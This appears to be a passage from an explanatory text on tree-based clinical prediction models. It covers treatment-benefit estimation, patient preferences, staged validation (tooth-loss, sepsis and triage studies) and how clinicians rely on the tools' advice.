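Estimating a treatment's benefit takes far more data than predicting outcomes. In a leaf with 50 patients on each treatment and success rates near one half, the estimated benefit has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. An observed benefit of 15 points could reflect a true benefit anywhere from slightly below zero to 35 points. The developer also cannot check the estimate for an individual patient, because each patient receives only one of the treatments.

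Searching through many groups adds a risk of false discoveries. If a treatment helps everyone equally and a researcher tests 20 unrelated groupings at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 64%.

*Dense random survival forests identify interpretable patient profiles with heterogeneous treatment benefit* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a close relative of the causal forest to a large trial of panitumumab, a drug for bowel cancer that has spread. Doctors already knew that the drug's benefit varies. It blocks a growth signal at the surface of the cancer cell, but certain mutations in the KRAS gene keep the signal going inside the cell, so patients whose tumours have these mutations do not benefit.

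Their forest gives each possible question a score with two parts, both between 0 and 1:

score = *w* × (how well the question helps to predict survival) + (1 − *w*) × (how strongly the drug's benefit differs between the two groups)

Suppose *w* is 0.5. A question that scores 0.4 for prediction and 0.1 for the difference in benefit gets a combined score of 0.25, while one that scores 0.2 and 0.8 gets 0.50, so the forest chooses the second question. If *w* were 1, the forest would choose questions only by differences in survival.

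The team then groups patients who often reach the same leaf and describes the groups with a single readable tree. It also checks whether the differences in benefit are larger than chance would produce.

In the panitumumab trial, the method identified a profile of patients in whom the drug delayed cancer growth. Li and colleagues present the result as a guide for research and the design of future trials, not as advice for doctors to follow now. Three of the six authors work for Amgen, which makes the drug. A profile found by searching one trial's data needs confirmation in other patients before a hospital builds it into software.

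### Preferences as an input, a filter or a weight

The best treatment also depends on what the patient wants. A developer can build these preferences into the software at three points, with quite different results.

The invented tree uses preference as an input, so it reproduces how past doctors responded to a wish to go home. If they had overruled nearly everyone who asked to go home, the tree would recommend against it for nearly all such patients. With the same input, a model that predicts recovery may show that patients who want to be at home recover faster there, but it doesn't count following their wish as a benefit in itself.

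A filter removes options before the software ranks the rest. In the Indian study of HIV-TRePS, Revell and colleagues considered only combinations of ten locally available drugs and left out an older drug because of its toxicity. They then looked for combinations that were cheaper than the prescribed one and had a higher predicted chance of success. They found at least one for 85% of the cases, with an average saving of $364 a year, or 41%. The chances of success are only predictions, made by forests with an AUC of 0.64 in these patients.

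Filters work well for firm limits, such as an allergy, a drug the clinic cannot get or a treatment the patient refuses. They are too strict for a mild preference. If a patient says "I'd rather be at home" and the software removes inpatient rehabilitation from the list, the patient never learns how much it might have helped.

Software can use weights to balance a treatment's expected benefit against its burden on the patient. Suppose a patient's chance of walking unaided is 0.70 after inpatient rehabilitation and 0.60 at home. If the patient dislikes being away from home, the software subtracts a number for that burden from the value of inpatient rehabilitation.

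| Burden of being away | Value of rehabilitation | Value of home | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55 | 0.60 | Home |
| 0.05 | 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 | 0.60 | Rehabilitation |

A burden of 0.15 means that the patient would go to the ward only if it raised the chance of walking unaided by more than 15 percentage points. The two patients in the table have identical medical records and predictions, but they should get different advice. The advice changes at a burden of 0.10, the difference between the two chances.

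Few people can put a number on the burden of being away from home. When there are only two options, a nurse can instead ask, "Out of 100 people like you, about 70 walk unaided after a stay on the ward and about 60 after going home. Is that difference worth the time away to you?" Explicit weights become more useful when several outcomes must be balanced, such as walking, falls and pain, but even experts find these weights hard to set. Chia and colleagues considered training their models to treat some errors as worse than others, but they would first have had to decide how bad an unnecessary operation is compared with a missed problem.

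The calculation needs a predicted outcome for each option, which a model that imitates past decisions cannot provide. Any confounding in the predictions also biases the calculation. If the ward's true success rate for this patient is 0.62 instead of 0.70, the benefit is only 0.02, which is too small to justify admitting even the patient with a burden of 0.05, who should go home.

Software that ignores preferences will often recommend treatments that patients turn down. In a Chinese study of Watson for Oncology that Wu and colleagues describe, 8.7% of the disagreements over treatment after breast cancer surgery arose because the patient refused. Another 19.6% arose because patients declined a treatment their insurance did not cover.

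The Utah diabetes tool leaves the patient and doctor to weigh the treatment options. They first choose a blood sugar goal and a period of three or six months. The tool then compares up to three drug options by predicted chance of success, side effects, cost and insurance coverage, and shows the likely effect of losing weight. Between October 2018 and December 2020, 70 users opened the tool for 554 patients. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Improve Chronic Disease Care* does not compare these patients with patients whose doctors did not use the tool, but it mentions that a study of the tool's effect on patient outcomes was under way.

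## Testing the model before clinicians depend on it

Developers can find many of a model's faults by running a series of tests, each more expensive and closer to real use than the last.

| Test | What the developer learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Patients held out of training | Whether the model learned more than chance patterns in its training data | Whether it works on later records or elsewhere, and whether all the records share an error |
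| Patients from a later period | Whether it still works after changes in patients, treatment and coding at the same hospital | Whether it works at other hospitals |
| Patients at another site | Whether it depends on one hospital's patients and habits | Whether live data match stored records |
| Silent run | How many alerts it would send, and how accurate it is on live data | How clinicians respond |
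| Study of effects on care | Whether treatment and outcomes change | Whether the same happens at other hospitals or in later years |

Collins, Moons and colleagues write in the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024) that there is no such thing as a validated prediction model. A good result applies only to the kind of patients, the place and the period that the test covered.

### Held-out patients, later patients and another site

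*Evaluating Modeling and Validation Strategies for Tooth Loss* (Krois, Graetz and colleagues, 2019) ran the first three tests on the same data. The study followed 627 patients with gum disease in Kiel and Greifswald, Germany, and tried to predict which of their 11,651 teeth they would lose. They lost 880. The table shows the results for the random forest.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC in training data | AUC in test | Sensitivity | Accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting "kept" |
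|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cities | Other patients in both | 0.84 | 0.77 | 10% | 92% | 92% |
| Kiel, earlier patients | Kiel, later patients | 0.84 | 0.77 | 10% | 91% | 91% |
| Greifswald | Other patients in Greifswald | 0.88 | 0.77 | 8% | 95% | 95% |
| Greifswald | Kiel | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Kiel | Greifswald | 0.84 | 0.78 | 19% | 94% | 96% |

The forest was right for at least 90% of teeth in every test, but never more often than a program that always predicts "kept". Logistic regression, a single tree and boosted trees did no better than that program either. When trained on data from Greifswald, the forest found practically none of the teeth that patients in Kiel lost. Krois and colleagues concluded that none of the models would be useful in a clinic. *Association, prediction, generalizability* describes a similar test across several dental centers. Age, smoking and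 the number of remaining teeth were clearly associated with tooth loss, but no model predicted it well enough to be useful.

The threshold partly explains the poor sensitivity. Krois and colleagues flagged a tooth only if its predicted risk was above 50%, which few teeth reach when fewer than 8% are lost. With an AUC of 0.77, the forest would have found more of the lost teeth at a lower threshold.

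Most of the fall in AUC from 0.90 in the Greifswald training data to 0.75 in Kiel came from an inflated training figure, since a Greifswald forest reached only 0.77 on new patients in Greifswald. Krois and colleagues attribute the inflation to overfitting. It would also arise if they resampled the training data by tooth instead of by patient. Age, sex and number of teeth together nearly identify a person, so a forest could match a tooth to others from the same patient. Logistic regression can't fit individual patients this closely, and with both cities combined its AUC was 0.80 in both training and testing.

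Developers have to keep all of a patient's records on the same side of the split between training and test data. In *Artificial Intelligence in Gingival Recession Assessment and Treatment Planning*, Sieradzki and Górski (2026) reviewed 12 studies of software for receding gums and related features, and found that few research teams made clear whether they had kept teeth or images from one person together.

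### High accuracy from weak tests

One of the 12 studies, *Machine Learning Based Software to Predict the Type of Gingival Recession Surgery* (Karagöz, Bakirarar and colleagues, 2025), trained a random forest of 100 trees on 132 teeth to recommend one of four operations for covering an exposed root. For 86.4% of the teeth, its recommendation in cross-validation was the operation the surgeons had performed. Always recommending the most common operation would have matched the surgeons' choice for 38%.

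Cross-validation uses only the development data, so it cannot expose faults that affect all of that data. For example, dentists measured four of the 14 inputs, including plaque and gum thickness, six months after the operation, so a surgeon choosing an operation doesn't have these values yet.

The label, which is the operation each tooth received, is also a problem. Karagöz and colleagues write that they assigned teeth to operations from a randomization list. If so, the label contains no clinical judgment, and nothing recorded before surgery should predict it. Yet the groups were very different from the start. All 45 teeth that received one type of graft were central incisors, compared with 8 of the 50 teeth in the largest group. Whatever the reason, the forest learned to predict which operation each tooth received, so its predictions don't show which operation works best.

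The published accuracy for each operation appears to be wrong. The forest was reportedly right for 97.8% of the 21 teeth treated with a flap and platelet-rich fibrin (a clot made from the patient's blood), but no whole number of teeth out of 21 gives that percentage. It does match 44 of the 45 grafted teeth. All four percentages fit the group sizes if three of them are listed beside the wrong operation, and the correct answers then total 114 of 132, or 86.4%. Sieradzki and Górski repeat the 97.8% in their review, but they note that the team tested the forest only on the data used to develop it.

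Accuracy can also rise because the same people supply the training labels and the correct answers. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis of Tooth Prognosis Using Artificial Intelligence*, asked 16 examiners to grade the outlook for 2,359 teeth from 1 (hopeless) to 5 (good). Three of the examiners, all experienced specialists, later agreed on a grade for each tooth, and the team used these agreed grades as the correct answers. A single decision tree trained on all 16 examiners' grades matched the agreed grade for 84% of the teeth. When the team removed the three specialists' grades from training, the figure fell to 75%. Both figures measure agreement with the specialists' opinions, not whether the teeth lasted.

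### The Pennsylvania sepsis forest

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Giannini, Ginestra and colleagues (2019) built a random forest to warn of its severe forms at three University of Pennsylvania hospitals. The system went live in 2016, so it is old, but the team documented every step from the training data to the effect on patients.

The model's 100 trees were trained on 162,212 hospital stays that ended between July 2011 and June 2014. Only 950 of these stays, about 0.6%, were cases. The 587 inputs covered demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. For some measurements, the inputs included the minimum, maximum, average and rate of change over the previous 24 hours. The model's AUC was 0.88 in ten-fold cross-validation.

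The team then tested the forest on 10,448 stays from October and November 2015. Its sensitivity was 26%, its specificity 98% and its positive predictive value 29%. It flagged 347 patients, so the published percentages imply roughly these results:

| | Severe sepsis or septic shock | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 101 | 246 | 347 |
| Not flagged | 286 | 9,815 | 10,101 |
| Total | 387 | 10,061 | 10,448 |

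The forest missed about three quarters of the cases, but it may still have ranked patients as well as it did in cross-validation, because a model with an AUC of 0.88 can have a low sensitivity if the threshold is high. Giannini and colleagues don't report the AUC for the later patients, which would have shown whether the ranking got worse.

### How the label changes the results

About 3.7% of the later patients were cases, six times the share in the training data. The main reason is probably that the team changed the definition of a case.

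| | Training | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis code for severe sepsis or septic shock | Required | Not used |
| Positive culture | Blood | Blood or urine |
| Signs of shock | Lactate above 2.2, or systolic blood pressure below 90 | Lactate above 2.2; for septic shock, also systolic blood pressure below 90 |
| Signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse | Not required | At least three of four |
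| Share of stays that were cases | 0.6% | About 3.7% |

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. Giannini and colleagues chose a narrow training label so the forest would learn from unmistakable cases. They note that up to half of patients with sepsis have no confirmed source of infection. They acknowledge that nobody outside the team had validated their definitions.

The change in case definition affects every reported figure. If the share of cases had stayed at 0.6%, the later group would have contained about 61 cases. Even if the forest had flagged all of them, its positive predictive value would have been only 61/347, or 18%, instead of 29%. Its sensitivity could have been much higher than 26%, because the narrow definition covers the most obvious cases.

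Both definitions also depend on which tests doctors ordered. In the later test of the model, a patient without a lactate result counted as a non-case, however ill the patient was. Some of the 246 false alarms may have been for patients whose sepsis nobody tested for.

### How the alert threshold changes the results

The team set the threshold to produce an average of ten alerts a day across the three hospitals. They wanted to avoid alert fatigue, in which clinicians who receive too many warnings begin to ignore them. This is a sensible way to limit workload, but it leaves out the comparison that Van Calster and colleagues recommend, between the harm of a missed case and that of a false alarm.

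A limit on alerts also limits sensitivity. To find half of the 387 cases with a positive predictive value of 29%, the forest would have had to flag about 670 patients, nearly twice as many as it did. The true number would be higher because the additional patients would have lower predicted risks. A reader who sees only "sensitivity 26%" cannot tell how much of the low sensitivity is due to the forest and how much is due to the limit on alerts.

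### Calibration plots and decision curves

In a calibration plot, the horizontal axis is the predicted risk and the vertical axis is the share of patients who had the outcome. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal.

Suppose a forest predicts a risk of about 5% for each of 200 patients, and 10 of them return to hospital. Their point is on the diagonal of the calibration plot. The forest predicts a risk of about 30% for another 100 patients, but only 18 return, so their point is below the diagonal. With 100 patients, the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 27%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The plot shows that the forest overestimates only the higher risks, whereas the totals alone, 40 predicted returns and 28 actual ones, would suggest that it overestimates all of them.

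Giannini and colleagues published no calibration plot, so readers cannot tell what risk the alert threshold corresponded to. However, the alerts did not display a probability, so clinicians could not be misled by a wrong one.

A decision curve shows a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, which helps when clinicians disagree about how many false alarms they would accept for each true case. Normally the model flags fewer patients as the threshold rises, but the Pennsylvania team published results for only one set of flags. The table therefore keeps those flags fixed and changes only the weight of a false alarm, with results given per 1,000 patients.

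| Threshold | False alarms that equal one true case | Net benefit of the forest's flags | Net benefit of flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 9 | 17 |
| 5% | 19 | 8 | −14 |
| 10% | 9 | 7 | −70 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 | −204 |
| 30% | 2.3 | −0.4 | −376 |

Flagging nobody scores zero, so following the forest's flags is the best of the three policies for thresholds between about 3% and 29%. Clinicians who would accept 49 false alarms to find one case (a 2% threshold) would do better to assess every patient, and those who would accept only two (a 33% threshold) would do better to flag nobody.

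Net benefit counts each case found as a gain. If doctors already know the patient has sepsis, or if an early warning doesn't change the treatment, the real benefit is smaller.

### Results by patient group

A model can do well on average but poorly for some patients. The hypothetical forest that predicts returns to hospital found 24 of 30 cases, a sensitivity of 80%. Suppose it found 21 of the 24 cases among patients with earlier visits (88%) but only 3 of 6 among patients new to the hospital (50%). New patients have more gaps in their records, so the difference is plausible. But with only six cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The hospital needs more data to tell whether the forest is worse for new patients, and it should publish the number of cases with each percentage.

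The Pennsylvania figures show how often the forest flagged different groups during the silent run.

| Group | Patients | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11,802 | 825 | 7.0% |
| Black | 8,664 | 551 | 6.4% |
| Main teaching hospital | 13,990 | 1,189 | 8.5% |
| Penn Presbyterian Medical Center | 8,290 | 351 | 4.2% |

These shares do not show whether the forest was equally accurate for each group, since one group may have had more sepsis than another. Checking that requires the sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration for each group, which the team did not report.

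Results by group can mislead if the label is less complete for some patients. If doctors order fewer lactate tests for one group, its untested cases are labeled as non-cases. The forest could miss them without lowering its measured sensitivity.

### The silent run

From January 1 to June 15, 2016, the Pennsylvania random forest made predictions from live records without alerting anyone. It covered patients outside intensive care who had been in the hospital for more than 24 hours and updated its predictions as new data arrived. The team left one of the three hospitals out of the analysis because that hospital was changing to a new record system.

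The forest flagged about 7% of patients, compared with 3.3% in the test on stored records. Giannini and colleagues don't explain the difference. Part of it may come from the missing hospital, because flag rates differed between sites. A hospital that had planned its staffing around the 3.3% rate would have faced about twice as many alerts per patient as it expected.

In the silent run, flagged patients who developed severe sepsis or septic shock were flagged a median of six and a half hours before onset. A quarter of them were flagged less than 50 minutes before onset, and another quarter more than 53 hours before. Of all flagged patients, 11% already met the definition at the time of the flag, so those flags came too late to be predictions, and 30% met it within 48 hours.

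A model's accuracy is easiest to measure before clinicians see its alerts. Once they do, they may treat a patient early enough to prevent septic shock, and the useful warning then counts as a false alarm. They may also order more lactate tests and find cases that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

A silent run has to last until enough cases have occurred. If the hypothetical forest found 24 of 30 cases during its run, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. At a return rate of 3%, the hospital would need about 1,000 patients to see even 30 cases.

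### Did the alerts change care?

On June 16, 2016, the system began sending alerts to nurses, doctors and a coordinator for ward emergencies. Each alert was a request to examine the patient and did not require treatment. Giannini and colleagues compared the 2,137 patients flagged over the next eight months with the 1,540 flagged during the silent run.

| | Silent run | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
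| **Within three hours of the flag** | | |
| Routine blood tests | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Rapid infusion of fluid | 21.7% | 25.5% |
| Lactate test | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| Blood cultures | 14.0% | 15.7% |
| Any antibiotic | 17.3% | 16.9% |
| **Later** | | |
| Moved to intensive care | 25.6% | 26.1% |
| Median time until that move | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| Died in hospital | 10.6% | 10.3% |

Clinicians ordered slightly more routine blood tests and lactate tests and gave more fluid. Chance would not easily explain these increases, but the rise in lactate tests was only about one for every 27 alerts. Clinicians did not give more antibiotics, the main treatment for the infection.

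Mortality did not change detectably, but the figures are compatible with anything from a small benefit (2.3 fewer deaths per 100 flagged patients) to a small harm (1.7 more).

The clearest change was in the time to intensive care, which fell from 24 hours to 8 among patients whose doctors had not yet ordered the usual tests or antibiotics for sepsis. It did not change significantly among the others. This fits the team's main explanation for the weak overall effect, that clinicians often already suspected what the forest predicted. A staff survey also indicated this. Giannini and colleagues add that many alerts came while the patient still looked well, when it is unclear what a doctor should do.

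The two periods covered different seasons, and anything else that changed at the hospitals in 2016 could have affected the results. The team did not adjust for differences between the patients, although those flagged in the alert period were slightly older and more often emergency admissions. The faster moves to intensive care may therefore have had a cause other than the alerts.

*Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients* (Sjövall and Persson, 2022) describes a randomized trial in Malmö, Sweden, of a machine learning algorithm that may not be based on trees. The trial randomly assigned 305 intensive care patients to standard care or to care with sepsis alerts. The algorithm made predictions for everyone, but nobody saw the predictions for the standard care group. That group therefore served as a silent run, and comparing the two groups measured the effect of the alerts.

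A trial that randomly assigns patients to care with or without the sepsis model needs many patients to detect a change in mortality. With about 150 patients per group and a death rate of 10%, a difference of up to about 7 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The same staff may also treat both groups and become more alert to sepsis in all their patients, which makes the model's effect look smaller. Randomly assigning whole wards instead reduces this problem but requires more patients.

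### What the checklists require

The TRIPOD+AI checklist, which Collins and colleagues published in 2024 to replace a 2015 version, helps readers judge these tests. It lists 27 items that a team should report when it develops or tests a prediction model, whether the model uses regression or machine learning. Under its definitions, the test data must not include any patient from the training data and should represent the people for whom the model is intended. Evaluation covers ranking, calibration and clinical usefulness, and the checklist names decision curves as a way to assess usefulness. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a way to score how completely a study follows the checklist.

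Other guidelines cover the later tests. DECIDE-AI applies to the software's early use by clinicians, including safety and how people work with it. SPIRIT-AI applies to the plan of a clinical trial, and CONSORT-AI applies to its results.

A study can be reported completely and still test its model poorly. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which replaces a 2019 version, is a set of questions for judging whether a model was developed soundly and whether its reported performance is likely to be too high or too low. It has 16 questions about development and 18 about evaluation, covering the patients and data sources, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. Users also judge whether the patients, inputs and outcome match the model's intended use.

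In *Machine Learning in Predicting Tooth Loss* (2022), Hasuike, Watanabe and colleagues applied the 2019 version to five studies, including those by Krois and by Lee. Most of the models had an accuracy above 80%, but all five studies had a high risk of bias. In Lee's study, the rules for including patients were unclear. In all five, the people who judged the outcome knew the inputs. A dentist may pull a tooth because it is loose, for example, so a model that uses looseness as an input partly predicts the dentist's rule. In the four studies that tested their models, too few patients or teeth had the outcome.

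Hasuike and colleagues consider some of these faults unavoidable, since no dentist can decide on an extraction without examining the tooth. Krois and colleagues followed the TRIPOD checklist of the time, but their study was still rated high-risk. Because they reported sensitivity and the accuracy of predicting "kept" for every tooth, readers can see that 90% accuracy did not make the model useful.

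## How clinicians judge the tools and rely on them

When alerts barely change care, as in Pennsylvania, the hospital needs to find out why. Clinicians may be ignoring good warnings, or the warnings may add nothing to what they already know. Their opinions of the software and counts of how often they follow it cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Opinion, agreement, reliance and benefit

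Clinicians' opinion of a system is what they say about it. Agreement is the share of their decisions that match its advice. Reliance is how much the advice changes their decisions, for better or worse. Patient benefit is how much better patients' health is with the system than without it.

Suppose a model advises on 100 patients, each with two possible treatments, and recommends the better one for 80. Clinicians on wards A and B accept 90% of the right recommendations, but those on ward A correct half of the model's 20 errors, while those on ward B correct a fifth.

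| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, clinicians accept | 72 | 72 |
| Model right, clinicians reject (under-reliance) | 8 | 8 |
| Model wrong, clinicians correct it | 10 | 4 |
| Model wrong, clinicians follow it (over-reliance) | 10 | 16 |
| **Decisions that agree with the model** | 82 | 88 |
| **Right decisions** | 82 | 76 |

Clinicians in Ward B agree with the model more often but make fewer correct decisions. A hospital that measured success by how often clinicians accept the model's advice would wrongly rank Ward B higher.

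If the model is right for a share *p* of patients, and clinicians accept a share *a* of its right advice and correct a share *c* of its errors, then

share of right decisions = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *c*

The clinicians do better than the model alone only if they correct more errors than they introduce. On both wards they reject eight right recommendations, so they would have to correct at least nine of the model's 20 errors. If the model were right for 95 patients, clinicians who rejected 10% of its right advice would introduce about nine errors. They would then do worse than the model alone even if they corrected all five of its errors. The formula also assumes that there are only two options. With more, a clinician who rejects a wrong recommendation may choose another wrong treatment.

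The table still doesn't show whether the software helped. If the clinicians on ward A would have been right for 85 patients without it, the software made their decisions worse, even though they were right more often than the model. Agreement also overstates reliance, because clinicians would have made many of the same decisions without the advice. Researchers can measure reliance by recording each decision before and after the advice appears, or by comparing clinicians who see the advice with others who don't. A right decision benefits the patient only if the treatment works and is given in time.

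### What staff thought of two systems

Giannini and colleagues found that the Pennsylvania sepsis forest sped up transfers to intensive care but did not detectably change mortality. About five months after the alerts began, the hospital's researchers spent six weeks asking nurses and prescribers (doctors and other staff who can order treatment) about each alert, 362 in all. Within six hours of the alert, 42% of the nurses and 16% of the prescribers who replied had found it helpful.

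Nurses replied for about half of the alerts and prescribers for about 30%, so the true share who found the alerts helpful is uncertain. For nurses, it could range from 21%, if every nurse who did not reply found the alert unhelpful, to 71%, if all of them found it helpful. The same calculation for prescribers gives 5% to 75%. The extremes are unlikely, but busy or annoyed clinicians may well have replied less often than others.

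Most prescribers and most nurses said the alert had not changed their view of the patient's risk. Prescribers were more likely than nurses to already think the patient had sepsis, which may explain why fewer of them found the alert useful. Critics complained of alerts about irrelevant findings or abnormalities they already knew about. Supporters mentioned better team communication and closer monitoring, which could help a patient even if the prescriber learned nothing new.

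In the silent run, many cases began more than six hours after the flag, so a doctor who answered the survey within six hours often could not know whether the warning was right.

Thai (2026) interviewed 27 nurses and clinicians between February and August 2025. All had used CARES-ML to assess patients before surgery. The software predicts intensive care stays of more than 24 hours and death within 30 days of surgery. Singapore General Hospital has used it routinely since 2023.

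The staff considered CARES-ML promising for unclear cases but of little use for routine ones. It displayed a general risk without clear instructions for responding to it, so some used it as a formality. The staff did not know enough about its inputs and had seen little evidence that it improved outcomes. They also described a fragmented screen, uneven training and uncertainty about who was responsible for acting on the result.

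The researchers chose people with experience of the system, so the interviews show a range of problems but not how common each one is. The study's abstract describes CARES-ML as machine learning but doesn't specify whether it uses trees. Most of the complaints would apply to any risk model. For example, if a hospital replaced a forest with a readable tree, nurses could still be unsure who should call the surgeon.

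### TriageGO in three emergency departments

TriageGO gives the most detailed evidence of how clinicians use a system that began as a random forest. It is the commercial successor to e-triage, the Johns Hopkins software that recommends a level of urgency for patients arriving at an emergency department. *Machine-Learning-Based Electronic Triage More Accurately Differentiates Patients With Respect to Clinical Outcomes* (2018) tested the original forest on the records of 172,726 visits and found an AUC between 0.73 and 0.92, depending on the outcome and the hospital. The forest rated 14,326 patients as more urgent than the middle level, 3, that nurses had given them. Of these, 6.2% needed critical care or an emergency procedure, compared with 1.7% of all level 3 patients.

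That test used stored records, so no nurse responded to the advice. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (June 2026), describe the version that nurses later used. Its inputs are:

- age and sex
- how the patient arrived, for example by ambulance
- heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and systolic blood pressure
- the main complaint
- current medical problems

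The software predicts three outcomes: critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery (an operation within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next), and admission to hospital. It recommends level 1 or 2 if the probability of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, and otherwise uses the probability of admission to choose among levels 3 to 5. Within seconds, the nurse sees the recommended level and a short written explanation derived from Shapley values. The nurse then states whether they agree and assigns the final level.

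A team led by Andrew Taylor compared 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in the northeastern US from the 180 days before and the 180 days after the launch at each department. The distribution of urgency levels changed considerably.

| Level assigned by nurses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 (most urgent) | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 or 5 (least urgent) | 23.9% | 35.4% |

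Nurses identified 83.1% of the patients who needed critical care, up from 78.8% before the launch. The share of patients they placed in levels 1 and 2 fell, so the improvement didn't come from calling more patients urgent. Their ability to identify patients who needed emergency surgery did not change significantly.

The improvement may be partly circular. Admission to intensive care counts as a need for critical care, but doctors decide whom to admit after a nurse has assigned the level. A more urgent level could make admission slightly more likely.

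The median stay in the departments also fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the team attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the software after adjusting for other factors. According to the news report *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), the study did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so it shows a change in care but not whether patients became healthier.

#### Nurses who agreed often and nurses who agreed rarely

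Nurses who often agreed with the software generally identified high-risk patients better than the software did alone, while those who rarely agreed always did worse than the software. This pattern alone does not show that nurses would do better by agreeing more often.

A good nurse will often agree with an accurate model even without seeing its output. Suppose the model is right for 80 of 100 patients, each decision has two options, and the nurse's errors are unrelated to the model's. A nurse who is right for 90 patients agrees with the model on 74, 72 where both are right and 2 where both are wrong. A nurse who is right for 70 agrees on only 62. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses with high agreement may simply have had better clinical judgment, including about when to trust the software.

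Results from New York give less reason to expect nurses to improve on a model. epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) summarizes a study of 46,912 visits to six Mount Sinai emergency departments, in which nurses predicted at triage whether each patient would be admitted. The model, which combined boosted trees with a language model that processes clinical text, was correct for 85.4% of visits, compared with 81.6% for the nurses. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone.

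The two studies measured different things. The Mount Sinai researchers combined two separate predictions, whereas the TriageGO nurses saw the advice and could override it based on information the model lacked. Predicting admission is also a different task from recognizing a patient who may die.

#### What else could explain the improvement?

Like the Pennsylvania study, this one compared periods before and after launch that fell in different seasons. The software launched between May 2021 and April 2023, when the pandemic was also changing how many people came to emergency departments and how ill they were. The staggered launches help because a single event would not have affected all three departments at the same stage, but a comparison with similar departments that did not get the software would have helped more.

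The launch may also have brought training and extra attention to triage. If so, some of the improvement could have come from reminding nurses to assess patients carefully, and that part might fade as the software becomes routine.

The people who evaluated TriageGO have a financial interest in it. Radiometer, a subsidiary of Danaher, sells the software, and Danaher funded the 2026 paper. Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson, who helped develop TriageGO at Johns Hopkins, work for Danaher and are entitled to royalties. Taylor and another co-author report research funding from a different Danaher subsidiary. The results may still be right, but an independent team should repeat the study.

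The financial benefit estimated in the 2026 paper also depends heavily on the analysts' assumptions. The three departments' revenue rose by $15.4 million as visits increased by 9.6%. Levin and colleagues estimate that the operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most costs are fixed, but by only $0.9 million if each visit costs the same as before. Both estimates assume that the software caused the increase in visits, and neither measures a benefit to patients.

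#### Is it still a random forest?

The 2018 paper states that the software was a random forest, and the 2025 news report uses the same term for the version that Taylor's team studied. The news report is a weak source on this point because it also wrongly says that random forests rely on neural networks. Levin and colleagues write only that TriageGO uses machine learning algorithms specific to each site. TriageGO may still use random forests, but a hospital that wants to know can ask the manufacturer for the type of model and the date of its latest change.

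Evidence on other triage software is no stronger. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, found mostly single-center studies, with too little information on whether clinicians accepted the advice and how patients fared.

### HIV doctors who chose twice

Unlike the triage study, an earlier study of HIV treatment recorded what each clinician intended to do before seeing the advice. In *Clinical evaluation of the potential utility of computational modeling* (Larder, Revell and colleagues, 2011), 23 experienced physicians entered the data of patients whose treatment had failed and stated which drugs they intended to use. They then received a report that ranked their own choice among the five combinations with the best predicted results, and made a final decision.

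The physicians changed 38 of 114 decisions, or 33%. According to aidsmap's *Free online tool may help doctors make treatment decisions for HIV-positive patients*, they adopted one of the suggested combinations in only five cases. In the other 33, they adapted the suggestions to the patient's wishes, likely side effects or their own judgment. Counting only exact matches would therefore put the report's influence at 4% of decisions, when it may have influenced a third.

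The word "may" is necessary because there was no comparison group of physicians who reconsidered their choice without a report, and some people change their minds just because they are asked twice.

The final choices contained fewer drugs than the original ones, and the models predicted that they would control the virus better. But the same models had produced the suggestions, so a physician who moved towards a suggestion would get a better predicted result even if the suggestion was wrong. The study needed an independent measure, such as later blood tests from patients who took the new combinations.

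Such tests were not available for most cases, because 104 came from past records. The researchers had planned to include 150 current patients in a separate part of the study, but stopped after ten because three new drugs had appeared that the models did not cover. All the physicians said they would use the system except one, whose patients had straightforward therapy.

Later versions of the system, HIV-TRePS, used random forests, but the 2011 abstract mentions only computational models, so it is unclear whether these physicians saw a forest's predictions. The type of model probably has little effect on the finding that doctors adapt advice instead of copying it, because these physicians saw a ranked list and not the calculations behind it.

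### What happens when the advice is wrong

A good system rarely gives wrong advice in everyday use, so researchers often study wrong advice in experiments. The experiments described here did not test tree models, so they are more useful for showing how clinicians respond to a recommendation than for predicting how often they would follow a particular random forest's errors.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Aubreville (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in images, once alone and once with advice from software. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of the consultations, an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after wrong advice.

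Time pressure appeared to make the errors from such reversals larger, but it did not make the reversals more frequent. Experts with more experience and more confidence in their own ability depended less on the software. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a clinician's confidence in a decision made with advice is weak evidence that the decision is right.

Reading an image differs from judging a row of codes, and 28 people are too few for precise rates, so the study is useful here mainly for its method. Because the experts first answered alone, Aubreville could count the right answers they changed to wrong ones after seeing the advice. A study that looks only at accepted advice cannot count these.

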